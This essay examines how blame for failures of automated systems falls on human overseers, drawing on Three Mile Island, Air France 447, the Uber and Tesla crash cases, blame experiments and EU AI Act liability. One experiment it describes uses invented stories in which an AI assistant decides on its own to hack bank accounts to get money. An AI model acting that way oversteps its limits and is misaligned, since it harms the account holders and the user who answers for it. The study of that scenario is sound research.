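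Pilots used to move an aircraft's control surfaces directly, but now they give instructions to a computer. What happens next also depends on the people who wrote the software, chose the sensors, certified the system and planned the pilot's training. Yet US regulations still make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation, and courts have consistently upheld that rule. When something goes wrong, the pilot is easy to blame because she is formally in charge and visible, while the others are far away. Blaming her also protects the technology's reputation, because people can go on believing that the machine works. The pilot is then a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the human absorbs the blame and protects the machine.

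Elish's term covers more than scapegoating, because nobody has to intend the result. Under US certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. But people are bad at taking over suddenly after monitoring for a long time. If the pilot fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so she is the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents can result from how components interact, even when no component has failed. A fraud-detection system that meets its accuracy target and has a working override button could leave a benefits officer in the same position as the pilot.

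### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe had accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The backup supply couldn't replace it, because someone had left its valves closed after a routine test two days earlier. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and a relief valve opened to release pressure, but the valve jammed open and cooling water drained out through it.

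The operators in the control room could see little of this. No indicator showed the position of the closed valves, and no instrument measured the cooling water level directly, so they had to infer it from a separate tank, which stayed full. With many alarms going off at once, they concluded that there was too much water and shut down the emergency pumps that had started automatically. This made the accident much worse. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its core melted. But the operators' decision made sense given the readings they had.

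Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story on the regulator's report opened with the operators, who had unintentionally made a small accident much worse because they couldn't tell what was happening inside the reactor. It mentioned only at the end that control rooms are often badly designed. Elish adds that the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks but chose not to shut the reactor down, and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

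She also criticises the presidential commission led by John Kemeny, which wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Her criticism seems a little unfair, since the commission found fault with the plant's management and the regulator as well as the operators. The press coverage is better evidence for her argument.

### Air France 447

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled because its wings met the air at too steep an angle. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

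Elish accepts that the pilots "should have had enough knowledge and time" to recover. But the aircraft's design made it harder for them to understand what was happening. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with his control stick, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the angle of the wings reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

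French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of causes, including the frozen tubes, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, and the crew's training, communication and responses. American news coverage focused on the pilots. A CNN story began with their failure to understand the situation. It reported only in its second half that Airbus knew the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish contrasts this coverage with a 1986 article in which an aviation expert promised that the computers on an earlier Airbus would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

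This case fits her theory less well than Three Mile Island. The pilots had working controls, an initial warning that correctly announced a stall, and a standard procedure for dealing with it. She replies that automation had weakened their skills, since the junior pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses. That is a good reason to hold the airline and the manufacturer partly responsible, but it doesn't clear the pilots completely.

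### A test drawn from her cases

Elish doesn't offer a checklist, but her argument implies one. A person is in a moral crumple zone if:

- they are formally responsible for the outcome;
- they lacked the control or information to prevent it;
- other people blame them beyond their share, while designers or managers escape.

Operators have varying degrees of control and information. If there was nothing an operator could have done, any blame is too much. Otherwise, the blame is too much only if it exceeds her part in the failure, which is often hard to judge.

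The Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, shows that an operator can lack control without getting the blame. In the 1980s a software error led to six known accidents involving massive overdoses. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine could deliver a dose while reporting that it had not, so the technician gave another. The *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in its headline. Elish suggests several reasons why the technicians were not blamed. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had faulted the manufacturer. The software had plainly malfunctioned, and the technicians could have known only from patients who felt pain.

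If Elish is right, blame sticks most easily to people who had *some* control and visibly did something wrong with it. The officer who confirmed the mistaken bank match is closer to the Therac-25 technicians, and has a good defence as long as somebody checks what her screen showed. Elish's point about timing may also help explain why benefits scandals, which emerged over years, did less damage to frontline staff than a sudden crash does to a pilot. But she chose her cases to introduce a concept, so they can't show how common moral crumple zones are. She also studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, rather than legal liability.

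### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Within days, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, had not yet published any findings.

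Its preliminary report, two months later, found that Uber's software had failed to recognise Herzberg correctly and that Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving. The NTSB's final report, in November 2019, added that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber hadn't designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it recognised that a collision was imminent, it held off braking for a second, a delay meant to prevent reactions to false alarms. Uber had also recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked whether they were paying attention.

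Even so, the NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor had announced no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

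Vasquez was formally responsible, and she had control that the Three Mile Island operators lacked. She had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It therefore seems fair to blame her for looking away, but it is less clear that she alone should have faced criminal charges. Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and had done little to keep her alert. Sterz and colleagues would call that oversight ineffective if a normal person could not help drifting off, though looking at a phone is more deliberate than that.

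Blame also did not fall on her alone. Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family and suspended its road tests. Prosecutors may have found it harder to prove a crime against a company than against a driver who was caught on video, which would explain the difference in treatment even if they had no bias in favour of technology. The police chief's early remarks are stronger evidence of the pattern Elish describes than the guilty plea is.

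### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

Much of the evidence in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) counts against McGee. He would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at the speed he was driving. He had pressed the accelerator to override Autopilot's limit of 45 miles an hour on that road. He also said he had known before the crash that noticing stop signs was his job, not the car's.

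The same order contains evidence against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but it gave McGee no audible warning of them and did not brake. In three months it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla had records of this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. According to its manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch it on where McGee was driving. Tesla had also claimed in a commercial, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial, but the role it gives the driver closely resembles a moral crumple zone.

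In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, which left about two-thirds of the blame with McGee, who had already settled with the victims. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against the company (Insurance Journal, 2026). McGee had enough control and information to deserve most of the blame, so to that extent he was not in a moral crumple zone. Tesla argued that he deserved *sole* blame, which would have shifted the company's third onto him as well.

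The type of case may explain much of the contrast with Tempe. A civil jury can divide fault by percentage, while a criminal court decides whether each defendant is guilty. Victims who sue also have a reason to pursue a company that can pay, not just the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that the people suing in *Benavides* had done nothing wrong themselves. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla.

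The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups that July, makes the case for blaming the driver. It argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the consequences of the driver's recklessness, and that Tesla is being held liable for offering one safety feature without several others: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber warns that such liability will discourage manufacturers from offering new safety technology.

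Its objection to the braking feature has some force, because a car that brakes for false hazards may be hit from behind. The objection is weaker for the other two, since General Motors had already included a map-based restriction and a driver-facing camera in its Super Cruise system in 2017. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also wants the verdict overturned or, failing that, the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory award, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

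### Doctors, caseworkers and loan officers

Other researchers have extended Elish's idea from accidents to everyday decisions. Tom Lawton and colleagues warn in a 2024 article that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for AI. In the arrangement they criticise, the AI recommends a treatment and the doctor checks it. The doctor remains legally accountable for the decision, but may understand little about how the system reached its recommendation and have little practical control over it. Lawton and colleagues would prefer systems that help doctors and patients decide together, which would return some control to the doctor.

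In his 2022 review of the 41 policies mentioned earlier, Ben Green argues that human oversight rules can themselves shift accountability. Because people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, he argues, the rules give agencies false confidence in flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability by blaming the frontline worker who had the final say. He would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. Poland's profiling scheme supports his doubts about oversight, but in the Polish, Dutch and Australian scandals most of the official blame still fell on institutions. Having a human in the process therefore makes it easier for an agency to shift accountability, but the attempt can still fail.

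Laws rarely specify what the human is for, which is part of the trouble. In "Humans in the Loop", the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles. For example, a person may be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, slow a process down, treat people with dignity, or be accountable when something goes wrong. These roles need different skills and resources. Correcting errors takes time and information, which someone who is there only to be held accountable doesn't need. A benefits agency might hire an officer to correct errors but give her only 90 seconds for each case. If a scandal followed, her main role would turn out to be taking the blame.

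Some workers already answer for decisions they did not make. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in American healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used at work, and identified three arrangements.

| Role of the AI | Who decides | What the worker answers for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The worker | Her own decision | A radiologist using a detection tool |
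| Arbiter | The AI | The AI's decision | A loan officer announcing a refusal |
| Manager | The AI sets the default | Any departure from the default | A recruiting director who disagrees with a recommendation |

The loan officers were in the most awkward position. One said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another had two customers in very similar circumstances. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only say that he was sorry. Branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. They thought the system hadn't accounted for the context, but they had little means of correcting it. Lee and colleagues call the mismatch between what workers answer for and what they decide "accountability-authority asymmetry".

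The interviews show that these workers had to answer for decisions they did not control, for example by explaining a refusal to an angry customer, but not that anyone lost their job or was otherwise punished for the system's errors. Most of the systems also did fairly narrow jobs, such as underwriting loans or scheduling shifts. Lee and colleagues call the systems agents because of their effect on the work, not because they were technically very autonomous.

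*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes software teams in which AI agents write code, automated tests check parts of it, and a human reviewer gives formal approval. As the agents produce more, the reviewer understands less of what she approves, and adding more automated checks makes this worse because she relies on them instead of reading the code. If a change she approved later causes an outage, the record will show her name. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) finds that people shift responsibility from the AI to the human when the two work as a team, which gives some reason to expect that she would be blamed.

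### Negligence, consent and the responsibility gap

The idea of a moral crumple zone can become an excuse for operators. Kroll and colleagues recommend generally assuming that the people operating a system are acting in good faith and making the best judgements they can. This is a sensible starting point for an investigation because it directs attention to the design. But McGee had ignored repeated warnings, and he isn't innocent just because Tesla was also at fault. One person can be fully to blame without reducing the blame that others deserve.

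Another objection is that some people knowingly accept responsibility. An airline captain has authority, training and pay that reflect it, and passengers may be safer because she can't pass the responsibility to someone else. Her consent is a reasonable basis for holding her to a high standard. Consent justifies much less if an overseer couldn't refuse the role, or if her employer didn't tell her how little she would be able to see. It also can't sensibly cover errors she had no way to see.

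In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give a more careful account of the responsibility that comes with a role. They consider a person who sets an AI agent's rules and limits before it starts work, such as a professor who lets an agent handle her correspondence. If the agent sends something harmful, she is answerable for it even if she is not to blame, because she could have taken precautions earlier. By the same reasoning, the agency and the software company should answer for the fraud system's rules, since they set them and the benefits officer did not.

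Many philosophers worry about the opposite problem, that nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that learn from experience and so behave in ways their makers and operators can't predict or fully control. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist. Khomkhunsorn, in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that there are gaps in accountability and in what he calls active responsibility, but not in culpability.

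The same case can involve both a responsibility gap, where nobody deserves the blame, and a moral crumple zone, where someone gets blame they don't deserve. Suppose the software company tested its bank matching properly and no reasonable test would have revealed the fault. Suppose also that the agency bought the system in good faith and the officer could not see the bank data. Nobody then deserves blame for the wrong suspension. But the claimant still wants to know why she couldn't pay her rent, and the agency, under pressure from a newspaper, disciplines the officer whose name is on the decision.

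The two can also occur together when many people are slightly at fault. If a programmer skipped one test, a buyer didn't ask about error rates and a manager set the caseload too high, perhaps none of them deserves serious blame for the claimant's loss. The officer is much easier to find than any of them. Elish likewise sees operators as absorbing responsibility when such gaps arise.

Organisations often try to close a gap in responsibility by naming a person who must approve each decision. If that person is the officer, the agency has someone to blame but no better way to prevent the next error. *The Responsibility Vacuum* recommends making someone responsible for a whole batch of decisions or for the system itself. At the benefits agency, this could be the manager in charge of bank matching, provided she can see its error rate and has the authority to switch it off.

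## Whom people blame: the experiments

Elish drew the idea of a moral crumple zone from accidents and how people talked about them afterwards. Psychologists test similar ideas with vignettes, short invented stories in which a person and an AI system cause harm together. They change one detail for some readers, such as whether a car has a manual mode, and compare how much readers blame each party.

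Most of these experiments measure the blame that observers assign. A few measure how responsible the overseer feels, which can be quite different. For example, a benefits officer may feel innocent when a newspaper blames her, or feel guilty about an error that nobody else would blame her for.

### Sharing an error with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* reports four experiments with 1,801 people recruited online. In each, participants read a story in which two teammates process bank loans and an internal investigation finds that the team made an error. Participants were not told which teammate caused it. Some read that the second teammate was a colleague, and others that it was an AI system. They used a slider to divide 100 points of responsibility between the two teammates. The table gives the human's average share when participants judged somebody else's team.

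| The team's error | Human's share with an AI | Human's share with a colleague | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified clients' finances | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| Put wrong numbers on files | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| Discriminated against applicants | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |

The researchers think people hold the human more responsible because they see the AI as having less freedom to act. In the experiment behind the first two rows, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 44 per cent of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they may have chosen ratings that justified their first answer.

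The slider also makes the result hard to interpret, because it offered only the two teammates and nobody could blame the bank, the software vendor or the manager who put the team together. A participant who thinks software can't be responsible for anything had to give all 100 points to the human, even if she saw no sign that the human had done anything wrong. Answers in that experiment varied much more when the teammate was an AI, so some participants may have reasoned this way. The results are good evidence that people are reluctant to leave responsibility with an AI, but weaker evidence that they would blame an employee if they could blame her employer instead.

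### Drivers who could have taken over

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) let participants blame the manufacturer too. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and kept 238 who passed the attention checks. Each read one of five versions of a story in which a car drives itself for a long time, meets a situation it can't handle and asks the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to take over and the car crashes. In one version Robyn is paying full attention. In the other four Robyn is distracted, briefly or for longer, either by choosing to use the car's entertainment system or by daydreaming.

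Participants rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer separately, each out of 100. In the paper's statistical model, the driver scored about 65 points above the car and 56 above the manufacturer. Participants blamed distracted drivers more than the attentive one, but whether the drivers had chosen the distraction made no significant difference. Participants recognised that distraction made drivers less able to take over, but they did not reduce the blame to match. An ability rating ten points lower went with a drop in blame of under one point, which is indistinguishable from no difference.

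Participants may not have thought the crash was unavoidable, so this result may be weaker support for Elish than it looks. Beckers and colleagues rely on research showing that people are slow to regain control after supervising a car for a long time, but they did not tell participants about it. The model's coefficients imply that participants rated the attentive driver's ability to take over at about 75 out of 100 and the distracted drivers' at about 41, so they seem to have believed that an attentive driver had a good chance of taking over.

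The distracted drivers were also less able to react because of their own lapse. Most people would not excuse a drunk driver for reacting slowly, and many participants reasoned similarly, saying that Robyn had accepted the job of supervising by using the car. That is a fair reason to blame someone who was looking for a podcast, but a weaker one to blame someone whose mind wandered, since this happens to most people who watch a reliable machine for long enough. The few participants who mentioned such limits blamed the driver less. About 80 per cent of those recruited had never or rarely driven a partially automated car, so they may not have known how hard it is to stay alert in one.

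An overseer may also be unable to act through no fault of her own. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that observers blame a person more if the system has a manual mode, even when she lacks the time or ability to use it.

*The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes the main experiments. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car in 2035 that swerved into another car and badly hurt both drivers. Half read that the car also had a manual mode, which its owner had chosen not to use. The other half read a story with no manual mode. The first group thought the owner was more responsible and more deserving of criticism and punishment than the second group did. Other Norwegian participants reacted similarly to stories about a surgical robot that cut an artery, an AI radiologist that missed a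 tumour and an investment program that lost a widow's savings.

A further experiment with 454 Americans suggests two reasons why people blame the owner more when there is a manual mode. The manual mode made them see her as more of a cause of the accident, and made it easier for them to imagine her preventing it. They blamed her more even when they read that the AI was less likely to err than a human driver.

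Even with a manual mode, participants in the Norwegian experiments held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the person, though by a smaller margin than when there was no manual mode. This differs from the result for Robyn, probably because her car was only partly automated and she was supposed to be watching it.

The effect of a manual mode on blame complicates Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to let an overseer override or stop them. An override lets the benefits officer change the outcome only if it works in time, but observers may blame her more because it exists, even when it works too late. Removing the override would be a poor solution, because she could no longer prevent the errors she does notice.

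### When people blame the machine or its developer

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. In the main cases, one drove and the other could override, according to Cosmos' *Blaming the driver in a 'driverless' car*. When only one made a mistake, that one got more blame, whether human or machine. When both did, people blamed the machine less. Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the study, concludes in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to clear the technology, and therefore its manufacturers, of blame.

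A study by Franklin and colleagues seems to contradict this, because people blamed automated cars more than human drivers in every situation it tested. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that who gets more blame depends on the comparison. Franklin and colleagues compared an automated car with a person driving an ordinary one, while Awad and colleagues compared a human and a machine in the same car, where one was supposed to correct the other. An overseer's position is closer to that of the human in the shared car, so Awad and colleagues' results are probably the better guide to how people would judge her.

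A person's role as the machine's supervisor may affect blame more than the fact that they are human. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously, so neither supervised the other. In the first two, participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and breaking one increased blame by about the same amount for humans and machines.

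In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much the AI decided for itself. In their stories, a man called Henry uses an AI assistant, which then hacks bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

| Story | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | – |
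| Henry asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | – |
| The same, with a developer who skipped safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Henry gets most of the blame when he orders the crime, but the AI gets more when it chooses the crime itself. Participants who read the bank-loan stories were not told who had decided what, which may explain why they gave most of the responsibility to the human. People still seem to judge humans more harshly for the same act. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and Henry decided to hack the bank, he scored 94 for blame, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision.

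Adding a negligent developer to the story lowered Henry's blame by about 13 points, or 0.4 standard deviations (p = 0.044), but did not significantly change the AI's. Henry's blame fell even though the new story also said that he had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised, against the developer's instructions. When Henry had ordered the hacking himself, adding a developer did not reduce his blame.

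This is the best evidence here that blame can move from a user to a company, but it is not very strong. The two groups came from separate studies, and people in the later one were about nine years older on average. Henry's blame also fell, by 21 points, in another study that added no developer and only described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carries out its plans. This suggests that people may blame the user less whenever the story includes more parties, even if the added parties are not people or companies.

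### How fault turns into money

An AI system is not a legal person, so a court can't hold it at fault, and anyone who blames the AI has to put that blame somewhere else. To study where that blame goes, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself, then divided it again after learning that the AI could not bear any.

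In the first round, 36 per cent of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. In one case, a manuscript leaked after an editor gave it to an AI system. Three of these participants each put 10 per cent of the fault on the author, 40 on the company, 35 on the editor and 15 on the AI, but they dealt with the AI's share differently.

These differences can matter a great deal in American courts because of liability cliffs, which are percentages of fault at which the amount someone pays or receives jumps. Without a cliff, each party bears its own share of the loss. If the loss is $100,000, a victim who is 49 per cent at fault receives $51,000 and one who is 50 per cent at fault receives $50,000. Under a rule that bars victims who are at least half at fault from recovering damages, the second victim receives nothing. Under contributory negligence, the strictest rule, a victim who is even 1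 per cent at fault receives nothing.

Other sharp cutoffs in liability help victims. Under joint and several liability, a defendant with any share of the fault may have to pay the other defendants' shares too, which protects the victim if those defendants have no money. One common compromise applies this rule only to a defendant who is at least 51 per cent at fault. The table applies these rules to the three participants' second answers, assuming the author lost $100,000.

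| What happened to the AI's 15% | Author / company / editor | Company pays its own share | Most the company pays with a 51% cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it went to the company | 10 / 55 / 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Everyone's share grew in proportion | 12 / 47 / 41 | $47,000 | $47,000 |
| Author and editor got more, company less | 25 / 30 / 45 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

If the editor can't pay, the author receives the amount in the last column. Three people who began with the same view of the case would therefore leave him with $90,000, $47,000 or $30,000.

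Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame goes to the user or victim. Assuming the company should absorb the AI's whole share, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 per cent). This figure includes people like the second participant, who only scaled up the remaining shares. Not counting such scaling as leakage, the rate was 27 per cent. Some of those answers may be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely give exactly the same percentages twice.

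The leakage only partly supports Elish. By the stricter measure, the user's share of the blame rose in 16 answers and the victim's in 13, so blame shifted to the victim almost as often as to the user. The users were also customers or professionals using an AI tool, not employees whose job was to oversee it.

The cliffs had little effect on how participants assigned fault. In the last round, participants learned the legal rules and saw a calculator convert their percentages into dollars. Among those who learned about a cliff, 10 of 258 answers moved across it, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. Overall, the share of answers on the victim's side of the cliff rose by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6. The participants who crossed did not mention the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to save his compensation,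 and gave almost the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's fault from 10 to 51 per cent, assuming, without support in the story, that it had promised to keep the data safe.

### How responsible overseers feel

The bank-loan experiments also asked some participants to imagine that they were the human teammate. These participants assigned themselves more responsibility when working with an AI than with a colleague in all three comparisons (48 points against 41, 59 against 48, and 56 against 45). The effects ranged from 0.24 to 0.52 standard deviations. One experiment asked about both perspectives, and participants gave themselves eight to ten points less responsibility than they gave an employee called Jo in the same position. An overseer may therefore expect less blame than other people would give her.

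People in these experiments only imagined the job, but in the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, 274 participants did a simulated version of it. They watched ten short videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and had up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out any it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In every group, participants could also reject all the actions.

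Participants who could select only one action felt much less responsible after a crash than those who could select two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. The reported test statistic implies that the number of options explained about 36 per cent of the variation in how participants ranked on felt responsibility. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly, and their ratings of the AI's differed only slightly, between the groups with one and six options. So overseers who felt less responsible mostly did not shift the responsibility to the developer or the AI.

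This may mean that employers can remove dangerous options without making overseers feel that the decision is no longer theirs. But only the group with one option made better decisions than the rest, so an agency that narrowed its officers' choices from six to two might not prevent more errors.

The larger problem is pseudo-choices, which Sterz and colleagues say give an overseer no real power. In the last round of the drone task, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. Participants with two or more options still felt more responsible than those with one. Their ratings may partly reflect earlier rounds, in which the right choice prevented a crash. Even so, the result suggests that people feel responsible when they appear to have a choice, whether or not it is real.

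People may see through the most obvious pseudo-choices. The participants who could select only one action could also reject it, but did so in only about 3 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not help. A better disguised pseudo-choice could be more convincing. Suppose the benefits agency gives its officer a button to clear a flag, but another department ignores what she enters. She will probably feel responsible for the suspensions until she finds out, and the experiments on manual modes suggest that outsiders will also blame her more. Her sense of responsibility is therefore poor evidence that her oversight works.

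Overseers' knowledge also seems to affect how they feel. In the mushroom-picking game used in *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), people's self-blame was related to their ability to recognise that the AI had misclassified something. This result fits Sterz and colleagues' condition of epistemic access better than the results for Robyn do.

### From invented stories to courts and employers

A vignette experiment can show that a detail changes people's judgements, because the versions of the story are otherwise the same. It is much less useful for predicting how much blame a real overseer will get, because participants read a few paragraphs of agreed facts, whereas in a real case the parties argue about what the overseer could see and when. Nguyen and colleagues came closest to a trial by teaching participants simplified legal tests for fault, but their jurors did not hear witnesses or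 discuss the case.

Jurors who blame an overseer may also increase what her agency has to pay, because American courts generally add an employee's share of the fault to her employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer, and the court held the employer liable for 64 per cent.

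An overseer's employer can still discipline or dismiss her, and these experiments provide little evidence about when it would. None of them had managers decide what should happen to an employee after an AI error. Managers know more about the workload and the software than participants do, but they also have a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't involve their own decisions.

The most consistent predictor of blame on the human is a duty to supervise combined with some visible means of stepping in. Robyn had both, and got most of the blame even though people could also blame the manufacturer. People blame the human less if the story makes clear that the AI chose the harmful act itself, and probably also if it describes a specific failure by a company. Listing the company as a possible target of blame is not enough, as Robyn's case shows. How humanlike the AI seems predicts blame less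 reliably. Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more if they see it as having a mind. But that perception did not explain the results of the bank-loan experiments, and among the mock jurors it was at most weakly linked to blaming the AI.

The benefits officer has a duty to check and a button that clears the flag, so people who know only that she confirmed a wrong suspension will probably blame her. They may change their minds if they learn that the agency knew about the faulty bank matching and left it running. The Tempe crash fits this pattern, since the police chief all but cleared Uber before investigators had published anything about its software. The jury in *Benavides* heard detailed evidence about Tesla's design and assigned the company a third of the fault. Two cases prove little, especially as they differed in many other ways, but they suggest that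 an overseer's best protection is an early investigation that covers the system and the organisation as well as her own conduct.

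## Overseer or organisation: who answers in EU law

Public blame costs an overseer money only if a regulator, a victim, a prosecutor or her employer can act on it. Suppose the benefits officer's queue contains another false bank match, but this time the claimant's file includes a letter from the bank that disproves it. The officer confirms the flag without opening the letter. The agency suspends the payment, and the claimant falls behind on her rent and has to pay €900 in fees.

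Although the officer could have caught this error, a regulator could not normally fine her for it under the AI Act, and in Germany or France she would probably not have to pay any of the €900. She is more likely to lose her job over the error than to have to pay anything.

### Fines under the AI Act

Article 99 of the AI Act provides for fines on "operators", defined in the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke as providers, deployers, product manufacturers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. All the duties in Article 26, as given on the European Commission's page, fall on deployers. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs and suspend its use if it presents a risk.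 The people assigned to oversight have none of these duties themselves, so they cannot breach them.

A deployer uses a system "under its authority", which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used. On this reading, the officer is not a deployer even though she uses the system, and neither are other employees who follow an organisation's procedures and work under its control. The organisation also remains the deployer if it brings in contractors to operate the system on its behalf. The guidelines are not binding and concern a different part of the Act, but the definition is the same throughout. An officer who secretly ran claims through her own chatbot might be harder to exclude from the definition, because she would be outside the agency's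 procedures and control.

The missed letter would not prove that the agency had breached Article 26 either. A regulator would need to show, for example, that the officer was untrained or lacked support. In setting the fine, it would consider the agency's organisational measures, whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and how much harm it caused.

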